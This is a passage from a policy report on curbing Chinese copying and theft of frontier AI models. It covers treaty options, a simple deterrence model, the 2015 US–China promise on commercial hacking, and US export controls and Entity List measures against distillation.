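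International law doesn't clearly treat spying for commercial gain more strictly than other spying. Several legal scholars and the Tallinn experts see no distinction between the two in general international law. A UN expert group's 2015 report on responsible state behaviour in cyberspace does not mention economic espionage, and CCDCOE concludes that no general prohibition exists.

The US has taken both sides. In its 2011 cyberspace strategy, it aimed to get other countries to recognise the theft of intellectual property as "unlawful and impermissible". Five years later Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said that remote operations on computers in another country do not in themselves violate international law (quoted by CCDCOE). Both positions suit the US, because it spies a great deal and its companies have a lot to lose from spying.

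Legal scholars disagree about whether peacetime espionage is lawful, and Terry (2020) sets out both cases in *The Riddle of the Sands*. Governments have spied on one another for centuries, but Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn’t (Always) Golden* argues that this practice can't create a customary right to spy, because a state that hides its spying makes no claim that it is lawful. Some states admitted to espionage after Edward Snowden's leaks, but too few to establish a rule. Moulin, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a book on cyber-espionage, describes spying as neither authorised nor prohibited. States want neither to outlaw it nor to create a right to it.

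The premise is therefore right about current law. The law is also what a treaty could most easily change on paper, because two states can forbid between themselves what general law leaves open. But Washington would also have to restrain its own intelligence agencies, and arms control depends on spying. In the 1972 treaty on missile defences, each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Scher and colleagues' draft expressly extends that term to cyber capabilities. An agency that broke into a data centre to check for forbidden training would also be well placed to copy the weights.

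The law on espionage by states doesn't apply to a private company that buys an AI model's answers through a reseller on its own initiative.

### Unequal gains and permanent losses

The INF Treaty required both the United States and the Soviet Union to give up missiles. A promise not to copy AI models would require China to give up more than the United States, because American developers have less to learn from weaker Chinese models, and several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The usual reciprocal threat, to copy China's models if it copies American ones, would therefore do little to deter it. The United States would have to offer or threaten something else, such as tariffs or access to chips.

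This imbalance could shrink. The US gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891, by which time American writers had long wanted protection abroad. A Chinese company that kept its own leading model private would have a similar reason to want a rule against copying. Both governments also have reason to keep powerful model weights away from criminals and terrorists. A promise to help each other catch such thieves would be much easier to keep than a promise not to copy.

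A breach of a promise not to copy would also be permanent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of the 97 production facilities that states declared. But inspectors could not confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a stolen model, because it could delete one in front of them and keep another.

However, a stolen model loses commercial value over time. MiniMax's quick switch to a new version of Claude suggests that the old version's answers were by then worth less. So a promise that failed once could still be worth having if it prevented the next theft. The loss of commercial value is less reassuring when a model has dangerous abilities, because a model that can help someone build a weapon will still be able to do so when newer models exist.

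### What the promise would forbid

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists clear lines among the conditions for successful arms control. Scher and colleagues similarly say that numerical limits, such as the 150-kiloton cap the superpowers put on underground nuclear tests in 1974, leave less room for argument over wording. No such line exists for distillation, as the dispute over whether to call it theft shows.

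Americans don't agree on a definition among themselves either. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 without objection, but *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports concerns that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of a provider's terms of service. Those terms differ between companies and change often. If a treaty used the same test, a company could change China's obligations by revising its terms.

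The article's narrower test, deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's abilities, would be a better basis for an international rule. China would only have to agree that its companies shouldn't open thousands of accounts under false names, not that distillation is theft. The rule wouldn't cover a company that bought answers openly, or one that stayed below the threshold for systematic extraction. Disagreement over the definition is a real obstacle, but negotiators could avoid much of it by seeking this narrower rule.

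### A model of the copier's choice

A simple model, this report's own, shows how these difficulties combine. An attempt to copy pays when

$$qG - C > d \cdot a \cdot e \cdot S$$

The left side is the copier's expected gain, where *G* is the value of the copy, *q* is the chance of getting it, and *C* is the cost of trying. The right side is the expected penalty. *S* is the size of the penalty, which the copier faces only if the victim detects the attempt (probability *d*), then establishes who made it (*a*), and then imposes the penalty (*e*).

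Suppose the copy is worth 100, and an attempt costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.8. The copier expects to gain 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75. If the victim detects half of all attempts, attributes 60 percent of those and punishes 30 percent of the attributed ones, the chance of a penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. To deter the copier, the penalty must then exceed 75 ÷ 0.09, or about 833, which is over eight times what the copy is worth.

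| Change to the example | Chance of a penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 833 |
| Imposition rises to 0.9 | 0.27 | 278 |
| Detection and attribution both rise to 0.9 | 0.243 | 309 |
| All three rise to 0.9 | 0.729 | 103 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Still, the example shows why a promise alone has so little effect. It adds no penalty and doesn't make attempts to copy easier to detect. Making punishment more certain helps a great deal, and in this example slightly more than big improvements in both detection and attribution.

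The model treats the copier as a single actor, although a company may get the benefit while its government faces the tariffs. It leaves out the cost of punishing, the chance of punishing the wrong company, and the reluctance that some officials surely feel to break a promise. Most importantly, it assumes a single attempt by a copier who will never need anything from the victim again, but the US and China deal with each other all the time.

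### The case for a treaty

If the parties deal with each other repeatedly, a copier also risks losing future cooperation. Let *V* be the value to the copier of all the future cooperation that a breach would end, so that the right side becomes *d·a·e*·(*S* + *V*). If the victim ended cooperation every time it identified a copier, *e* would be 1 and the chance that a breach would end cooperation would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With no other penalty, *V* would have to exceed 75 ÷ 0.3 = 250 to deter copying. If cooperation brings the copier *v* each year, starting next year, and the copier values each year's benefit at 0.9 of the previous year's, then *V* = 0.9*v* ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9*v*, and about 28 a year would be enough.

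Reciprocity works best when the victim can withdraw something the other side values without doing much harm to itself. Trade with the US is worth far more to China than any one model, but ending it would also hurt the US, and Beijing knows that Washington is unlikely to do so over a single theft.

The US and China already have a tacit bargain of this kind. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), it has helped keep their trade truce alive: Washington holds off on new technology restrictions while China supplies critical minerals. When the US tightened its chip rules on 16 November, Beijing said the move ran counter to their consensus and promised "necessary measures". US officials had already complained that Chinese rare earth magnets weren't arriving at the expected volume and pace. An unwritten bargain can evidently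 restrain both sides for a while. But customs officers can weigh shipments of magnets, so this bargain is a better precedent for minerals than for AI models. It also gave Washington a reason to hold back penalties.

Trump and Xi do have frequent opportunities to settle complaints. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that their November meeting was the third of the year, that they expected to meet again in December and that the truce runs until 10 January 2027. With more meetings expected, neither side can easily treat any one meeting as its last chance to cheat.

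A binding promise would also widen the choice of lawful penalties. A state can always respond to conduct it dislikes with unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing visas. It may take countermeasures, which suspend obligations it owes the other state, only in response to a breach of international law. If China had bound itself to stop copying and then kept copying, Washington could take countermeasures, and allies would find it easier to join in. In the model, this would raise both *S* and *e*.

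Those allies could also agree on penalties among themselves without waiting for China, which looks more useful than a promise from Beijing. The article on the House bill suggests common rules with Britain, Japan, Canada and France. A copier shut out of the American market can still sell in Europe unless Europe shuts it out too. If an agreement doubled both the penalty and the chance of its being imposed, the expected penalty would quadruple. During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their controls on exports to the communist states through a committee called CoCom, which did not need Moscow's agreement. Some banned goods still got through, most famously when a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers, but CoCom lasted more than forty years.

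Scholars of treaty compliance disagree about how much enforcement matters. In the 1990s the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly intend to keep their treaties, and that breaches usually come from unclear wording or a lack of capacity. On this view, clearer rules and regular meetings would do more good than threats. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance looks high because most treaties require little that states wouldn't have done anyway. A promise not to copy would require a lot of China, so their argument seems to fit better here, though the Chayeses' point about unclear wording does apply to distillation.

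The most successful arms control treaties worked partly because breaches were visible. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likens the convention's verification difficulties to those of AI. Detecting a breach isn't always enough to stop it, however. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its programme despite UN sanctions. The INF Treaty worked for decades, but when the US concluded that Russia was violating it, the main US remedy was to withdraw, in 2019.

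### Proposals for binding AI treaties

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed published draft of a binding AI treaty. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building such AI, not to prevent theft. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to sign it.

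The draft limits the hardware and training that frontier AI depends on, because inspectors can find large groups of chips. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine the training code and data.

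These limits would catch some distillation by accident. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token of text. Suppose a copier trains a model of 32 billion weights on 32 billion tokens, the earlier estimate of the size of the exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February. One pass takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the level that requires approval. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100s could finish it in under five days, outside any declared facility. On the same assumptions, training on Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would take about 6 × 10²² operations, enough to require approval, and an American inspector could examine the data and refuse.

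Weight theft would be harder to catch. The draft allows people to keep running existing models, and it acknowledges that nobody can stop them from using weights that developers have already published. A stolen model with a trillion weights, compressed to one byte per weight, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a thief could run the model on chips that no inspector was watching. This setup would serve only a limited number of users at once, but an intelligence service might not need more.

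Like older treaties, the draft relies largely on countries to enforce it themselves. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site. A country with credible evidence of a dangerous project could still act alone, starting with sanctions and going as far as sabotage or military strikes. These measures are meant to prevent superintelligence, and no government would attack a data centre because a company had bought a model's answers under a false name.

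The draft's protections for whistleblowers, which include confidential reporting channels and asylum for informants and their families, could be more useful against copying. The engineers who train a model usually know where their data came from, and a large copying campaign involves many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on the MIRI draft and addresses the similar problem of checking that nobody is doing forbidden research when countries don't trust each other to police themselves. It proposes using interviews, informants and intelligence. These methods are less certain than counting missiles, but they can work even when the object is small.

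The draft also creates a new risk for the weights it leaves unprotected. Countries would have to hand over copies of models trained in monitored runs if the treaty's technical body asked for them. The body must maintain "robust security practices", and a later article bars countries from accessing models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. But another article requires the body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the US and China to help them verify compliance. Negotiators would have to make clear that this doesn't include the models. Even then, the body would be a tempting target for theft because it would hold models from many developers.

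A treaty that limits how countries use a model would work only if the weights were already secure, because a stolen copy can run where inspectors aren't looking. The MIRI team lists better security for AI projects among the steps governments could take now, before any agreement. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests keeping weights inside protected hardware, which could give other countries a basis for checking promises about who may use a model and how.

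## The 2015 US–China promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015, during Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington, he and Barack Obama agreed that neither China nor the United States would hack the other's companies to steal technology for commercial gain. This is the closest precedent for a promise not to copy AI models, and one of the few whose effect anyone has tried to measure. Chinese hacking of American companies stayed low for about two years afterwards, but it had started to fall more than a year before the promise, so the promise can't explain the whole decline.

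### What the two governments promised

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), the two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China Daily (2015) printed the same clause, so both sides published the same wording.

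Those words are narrow, binding governments but not private hackers. By Obama's account, Xi told him that he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama answered that he couldn't guarantee every American's either (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). "Cyber-enabled" probably also excludes theft by an employee who takes a box of documents.

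The clause about intent leaves out even more. A government that hacks an aircraft maker to learn how a fighter jet works is spying for its own security, which the promise allows. This suited the US, which did a great deal of such spying and objected only to hacking that helped companies. Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, a 2018 brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that the promise might not protect defence contractors or companies whose products have both civilian and military uses, because the thief could always claim a security motive.

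The promise included no inspections or penalties. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases, with a hotline for disputes over those requests. Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions", and that he would still use sanctions against hackers if he had to.

Other governments soon adopted the rule. China made similar agreements with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and in November 2015 the leaders of the G20 (2015), a group of large economies, repeated the clause almost word for word. They dropped "knowingly", which makes it harder to plead ignorance, but replaced Obama and Xi's "will" with the softer "should".

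UN experts from 20 states, including China and the US, had finished their own list of eleven voluntary norms that June. The norm in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) that comes closest to covering commercial espionage asks states not to knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. This doesn't help much because the law doesn't clearly treat spying as wrongful.

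### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

China made the promise under pressure. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five officers from the Chinese army's Unit 61398 with hacking five American companies and a steelworkers' union. These were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. Prosecutors alleged that one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while the company was building nuclear plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state company. Another allegedly stole SolarWorld's cost figures and its lawyers' advice during a trade dispute over solar panels.

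The US had little chance of putting the five accused on trial, but Beijing took the charges seriously. It summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*).

The United States next threatened sanctions. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. At the end of August the Washington Post reported that his administration was preparing "unprecedented economic sanctions" against Chinese companies and individuals who had benefited from such theft. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith criticised this public deliberation as harmful (Goldsmith (2015), in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*), but the threat seems to have worked. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu,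 one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate before Xi's visit. Fortune (2015) reported that the two sides had reached "substantial agreement" after an all-night meeting and that the administration had apparently put the sanctions on hold.

### What FireEye counted

The main evidence on what happened next comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, an American security company that investigates break-ins. It covers 262 network compromises, in which hackers entered a victim's network from outside, between early 2013 and mid-2016. FireEye suspected that the 72 groups responsible were working from China or for Chinese state interests. American organisations' networks accounted for 182 of the compromises, and the other 80 were in other countries.

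FireEye plotted how many of these compromises were active in each month. The number was about 60 in February 2013, according to Segal and Laskai, and it fell from over 70 in April 2014 to under five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye must have counted each break-in in every month it lasted, because 60 or 70 new ones a month would have exceeded the total of 262 within half a year. The number would therefore also fall if victims removed intruders sooner.

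FireEye dated the start of the fall in Chinese hacking to mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. It saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. US intelligence officials largely agreed with the company's conclusions, according to *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016).

This is a before-and-after count with no comparison group, and it covers only organisations that hired FireEye, as CyberCureME's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say* points out. A change in FireEye's customers could have affected the count, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of over 90 percent, especially as FireEye saw more activity from other criminal and state hackers in the same period.

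FireEye still saw 13 Chinese groups break into companies in the US, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, compared with the 60 to 70 groups it had tracked in 2013. It describes ten episodes from around that period, including break-ins at four firms involved in making semiconductors or the chemicals for them. It did not report seeing business files leave the network after the promise in any of the ten, although in two the intruders seemed to be preparing files for removal. Those files concerned navigation software and technology for US military projects, so even a completed theft might not have broken the promise. FireEye says it often can't tell commercial spying from security spying without knowing what the thief did with the data.

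In June 2016, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word. Some of the hacking had moved elsewhere. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters (2016) of a flurry of new espionage against Russian government agencies and technology firms, and against targets in India, Japan and South Korea. One group had apparently stopped attacking American energy companies and started targeting Russian diplomats.

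### The return of hacking in 2017 and 2018

By November 2018 the US government no longer believed that China was keeping the promise. Asked whether China was violating it, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said "We think they are", but added that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported. According to Bloomberg, he said China's behaviour had worsened in the previous year and attributed the new hacking attempts to people based in China and "sometimes" to the government itself.

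The US Trade Representative gave a much harsher account two weeks later. In an update to an investigation under Section 301, the trade law the administration was using to justify tariffs, the office wrote that China "shows no sign of ceasing" its support for such theft, as MeriTalk reported. It also claimed that the theft had become more frequent and sophisticated over five years, with a noticeable increase since 2017, according to Tax Notes. The increase since 2017 fits what Joyce said, but the five-year rise is hard to reconcile with either Joyce or FireEye, since those years include the steepest part of the fall. The office also had a tariff policy to defend, so Joyce's mixed account looks more reliable.

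Prosecutors brought several cases in the same period. In December 2018 they charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. They said the two belonged to APT10, a hacking group that had worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The group had attacked more than 45 technology companies in at least a dozen US states, according to Axios' *DOJ indicts 2 Chinese agents for hacking U.S. organizations* (2018). It also broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave it a way into their clients' networks. DW's *US charges Chinese nationals with hacking* (2018) reported that the Justice Department accused China of breaking the 2015 pact.

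These cases show that hacking continued, but not how much. The Justice Department dated APT10's campaigns from about 2006 to about 2018, so they began long before the promise and continued after it. In October 2018, prosecutors also charged two Chinese intelligence officers and the hackers they recruited with a conspiracy lasting more than five years, according to *US Charges Two Hackers Linked to Chinese Intelligence*. That conspiracy ended in May 2015, before the promise was made, so it can't have broken the promise.

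The US administration still held off on sanctioning the companies that had gained from APT10's thefts, according to ETCentric's *U.S. Charges Members of China's Elite APT10 with Hacking* (2018). The G20 version of the promise seems to have worked no better. A briefing note for a later summit, *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations' prosperity*, concludes that the threat is "more significant than ever".

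### Why the hacking fell

The 2015 promise can't have started a decline that began in 2014. It may have kept the numbers low in 2016, and perhaps explains why Joyce still saw a dramatic drop in 2018, but the numbers are also consistent with a decline that would have continued without it.

The indictment fits the timing better, because prosecutors announced it in May 2014 and the decline in hacking began within weeks. In late 2015 US officials said that the Chinese military had scaled back its commercial hacking because of the charges. But prosecutors had named officers from only one unit, and FireEye's count covered 72 groups. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline, though it is probably the main reason China made the promise.

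The decline in hacking may have come from changes inside China, the explanation that gives Washington the least credit. Xi had been cracking down since 2012 on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, and in February 2014 he took charge of a new group on internet security. Such a crackdown might well have ended an arrangement that American prosecutors had described, in which Unit 61398 assigned an officer to build a "secret" database about the steel industry for a state-owned company. But the biggest reorganisation came only on 31 December 2015, when Xi put the military's hackers under a new Strategic Support Force. By then FireEye's numbers had been falling for a year and a half.

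Hackers may also have become harder to catch. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing was already planning to move commercial espionage from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security. If so, Xi gave up very little in 2015 and got an undisturbed state visit in return. The 2018 cases fit this account, because prosecutors charged people linked to the ministry rather than soldiers. A count of break-ins would also understate APT10's spying, since one break-in at an IT provider could open the networks of many clients. But stealth probably doesn't fully explain the drop in detected attacks. Joyce had access to American intelligence as well as security companies' reports, and he still thought that attacks had dropped.

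Segal and Laskai's other suggestion is that China did mean to keep the promise, but stopped complying when tariffs and restrictions on Chinese companies left it little to gain. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well either, because the hacking seems to have picked up in 2017, before the big tariffs of 2018, though relations were already getting worse.

One security company's customer data and a handful of officials' statements are not enough to separate these causes. Most likely, American pressure and Xi's reforms together brought the hacking down, and the promise then gave both governments a reason to keep it down for a while. The promise, made under a credible threat, did more than a sceptic would have predicted in September 2015, but its effect wore off within about two years.

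### What carries over to AI models

If a similar promise held for two years, it would outlast most of the commercial value of the frontier models it protected. To get one, the US would first need a threat that China took seriously, as the US had in 2015.

The wording would need more work, because the 2015 clause covers only one common kind of model theft well.

| Case | Would the 2015 wording cover it? |
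|---|---|
| An intelligence service hacks a developer and gives the weights to a company | Yes |
| An intelligence service steals the weights for its army | No, because the purpose isn't commercial |
| A company hires hackers to steal the weights | Only if its government knowingly supports them |
| An employee carries the weights to a foreign rival on a drive | Only if a government knowingly supports it and this counts as "cyber-enabled" |
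| A company collects a model's answers through false accounts | Only if its government knowingly supports it and this counts as theft |

The exception for security spying is a much bigger problem for AI than it was for solar panels. The same weights can be used to write advertisements and to find weaknesses in an enemy's computers, so a government could describe almost any theft of a frontier model as a security matter. Closing the exception would require both countries to give up espionage that they deliberately protected in 2015.

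The effect of a similar promise on weight theft would also be harder to measure. FireEye had a baseline of dozens of active break-ins a month. As of December 2025, no theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed, so nobody outside the intelligence services could tell whether such a promise had worked.

Distillation is easier to count from a provider's logs. Anthropic could compare traffic before and after a promise, as FireEye did with break-ins, but it would also be unsure whether a drop meant that there were fewer copiers or that they were hiding better. Copiers might also target developers in countries outside the agreement, just as some Chinese hackers began targeting Russia.

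But a distillation campaign doesn't need hackers and may not need help from any government. The three US agencies that accused Chinese companies in September 2026 wrote that Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns, but awareness is less than the "knowing support" that the 2015 promise forbids. Washington could ask for help with an investigation because both governments agreed in 2015 to cooperate on cybercrime, but each agreed to help only in ways consistent with its own laws. A useful promise on distillation would therefore need to make each government answer for its own companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Obama and Xi both declined to give that guarantee even for criminal hackers.

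## Export controls

The United States can restrict exports to China without China's agreement, and it has limited sales of advanced AI chips this way since 2022. An export control requires a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. These controls could apply to a model's weights, to a company that copies models, or to the chips the company needs. By the end of November 2026 the US government had withdrawn its control on model weights, hesitated to blacklist companies that copy models, and tightened its control on chips.

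### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others with a "presumption of denial", meaning it will normally refuse.

The regulations apply to goods made in the US, goods shipped from it, and foreign goods with more than a small share of American content, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains. The foreign direct product rule extends the regulations to some foreign goods with no American parts, if the manufacturer used American technology or equipment. This lets the US government control AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

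Some controls depend on who the buyer is. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips are going to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this rule still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Controls are stricter for foreign parties named on the Entity List. Suppliers usually need a licence to send them anything the regulations cover, and BIS usually refuses it. A listing doesn't freeze a company's assets or stop it from selling its own products.

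### The withdrawn control on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its control list. This control was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a larger rule on chips. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. BIS believed that no existing model had reached that level, but expected some to do so soon.

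The control left out open-weight models and any closed model trained with less computation than the most powerful open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open models grew. An exporter needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model above that threshold to any country, and BIS would normally have refused one for countries outside a favoured group. The rule also covered foreign weights if the developer had trained them on chips subject to US controls.

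BIS never enforced any of this. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced before then that it would drop the whole rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. The control on weights stayed in the regulations until BIS deleted it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

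The licence rule's withdrawal probably made little difference to theft, because such a rule works only on people who ask for permission. Anthropic would have needed a licence to store Claude's weights in a data centre in Brazil. A hacker copying the same file wouldn't apply for one, and would already have committed a crime by breaking in.

The control would have helped more against insiders. An engineer with permission to use the weights might not be guilty of hacking if he copied them, which is the gap in the cybercrime treaties. But sending them to a new employer in Shanghai would have been an unlicensed export, and a wilful violation of the export law carries up to 20 years in prison. The 2025 rule also attached security conditions to its authorisations for overseas data centre operators. Such conditions can make theft harder because they bind the lawful holder, who risks losing business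 by breaking them.

These controls would not have covered distillation, because no weights leave the developer's servers. The rule would also have caught few copies. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold, and DeepSeek published the weights anyway.

The Commerce Department could try to control access to a model instead of its weights. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student essay, links to a Cloud Security Alliance research note that describes such an attempt. In that account, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either of two models. The order would be drastic and the report is secondhand, so it needs confirmation. An access licence would at least cover the model's answers,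 which are what copiers want, but someone who opens accounts under a false name can also lie about nationality.

### Blacklisting the copier

BIS can already list a foreign company for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. It could use that power against distillation without waiting for Congress.

The obstacle so far has been political. In 2025 an interagency committee approved the listing of DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration then held the listings back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed their account in June. A senior State Department official had said in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. News of the delay would have lowered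 a copier's estimate of the risk.

Even when a company is listed, the listing may not stop distillation. Two of the companies in Anthropic's September report were already on the Entity List before the campaigns it describes, SenseTime since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025. American developers already refuse to sell to these companies, so a listing adds little. Hansen, who supports listings, concedes that copiers can get round them by opening new accounts.

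A listing threatens a company's supply of chips. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing policy a month later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals predate Anthropic's June complaint to senators about Alibaba, but they show that Washington can withhold something valuable from Alibaba, the company with the largest count.

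Listed companies can also buy through subsidiaries. In 2025, BIS issued a rule that would extend a listing to firms at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended it until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports that BIS has extended the suspension. The gap matters less for advanced chips, because the licence requirement based on a company's headquarters also covers its subsidiaries.

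On 23 November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and major Nvidia customer, with six other firms in Southeast Asia. It cited a significant risk that they were diverting advanced chips or might start to, and did not give model copying as a ground. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* describes the other six as affiliates of Megaspeed, but this seems wrong for at least one of them. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, identifies Apex Enterprise Solutions as Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Another firm, MSFusion, denied any equity links with Megaspeed.

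Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, criticised the listing because it lacked a "Footnote 4" designation. That designation applies a special version of the foreign direct product rule, so that foreign factories using American technology also need a licence to supply the listed company. McGuire argued that without the designation, the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia processors, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

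Tom's Hardware makes the stronger argument. A separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and BIS kept that rule in November. The listing replaces the case-by-case review that Megaspeed would otherwise face with a presumption of denial. The missing footnote may still leave Megaspeed with access to some slower foreign-made AI chips and networking equipment. Malaysia also said it would advise its data-centre operators not to serve any of the seven firms, which could hurt Megaspeed more than the missing footnote helps it.

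Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to challenge the listing through every legal avenue. Megaspeed had said earlier in the month that it took its obligations under US export law "extremely seriously". BIS gave no details of any violation by Apex. It can add a company to the Entity List without proving a violation in court, which makes the list quick to use but mistakes more likely.

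### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 8283, would use the Entity List against unauthorised distillation, which US officials call adversarial distillation. According to Hansen, the Secretary of State would assess which foreign entities had extracted model capabilities without authorisation, and the End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that decides on the Entity List, would then vote on whether to add them. The bill also provides for a public list of offenders, according to 何.

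A developer named in public could lose foreign customers or investors, but the main penalty is the trade restriction that follows a listing. A committee vote doesn't guarantee a listing. An interagency committee had already voted to list DeepSeek, but the White House's caution prevented it. Another vote wouldn't remove that caution, although a public list would make inaction more embarrassing.

Critics object most to the bill's definition, which relies heavily on breaches of a provider's terms of service. Suppose two Chinese developers each collect a million answers under their own names, one from a provider that forbids training on them and one from a provider that allows it. Only the first could face federal sanctions, even though both did the same thing. The critics' narrower test requires both account fraud and systematic extraction, so it would cover neither developer.

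The evidence for the offenders list is another weakness. Critics say the bill requires too little proof, so the government could rely on accusations from AI companies that compete with the accused. They want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. A summary would also help persuade allied governments. The evidence should be checked, because the US agencies' September advisory contained an error about GPT-5. Supporters can answer that a White House memorandum, NSTM-4, already treats foreign extraction as a national security threat that existing laws don't adequately address.

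The bill is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection by late July 2026, the last step that can be confirmed. Some reports describe this committee approval as passage by the House. Hansen was still urging the bill's passage on 15 November, which is consistent with it awaiting a vote in either the House or the Senate.

Congress could attach H.R. 8283 to the annual defence bill, as it usually does with measures that can't get a vote of their own. But Lau and colleagues, writing on 1 December, list four export bills being discussed for inclusion (the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security, MATCH and BLADE Acts), and H.R. 8283 isn't among them. The AI OVERWATCH Act would indefinitely bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to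 start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

### The chip rule of November 2026

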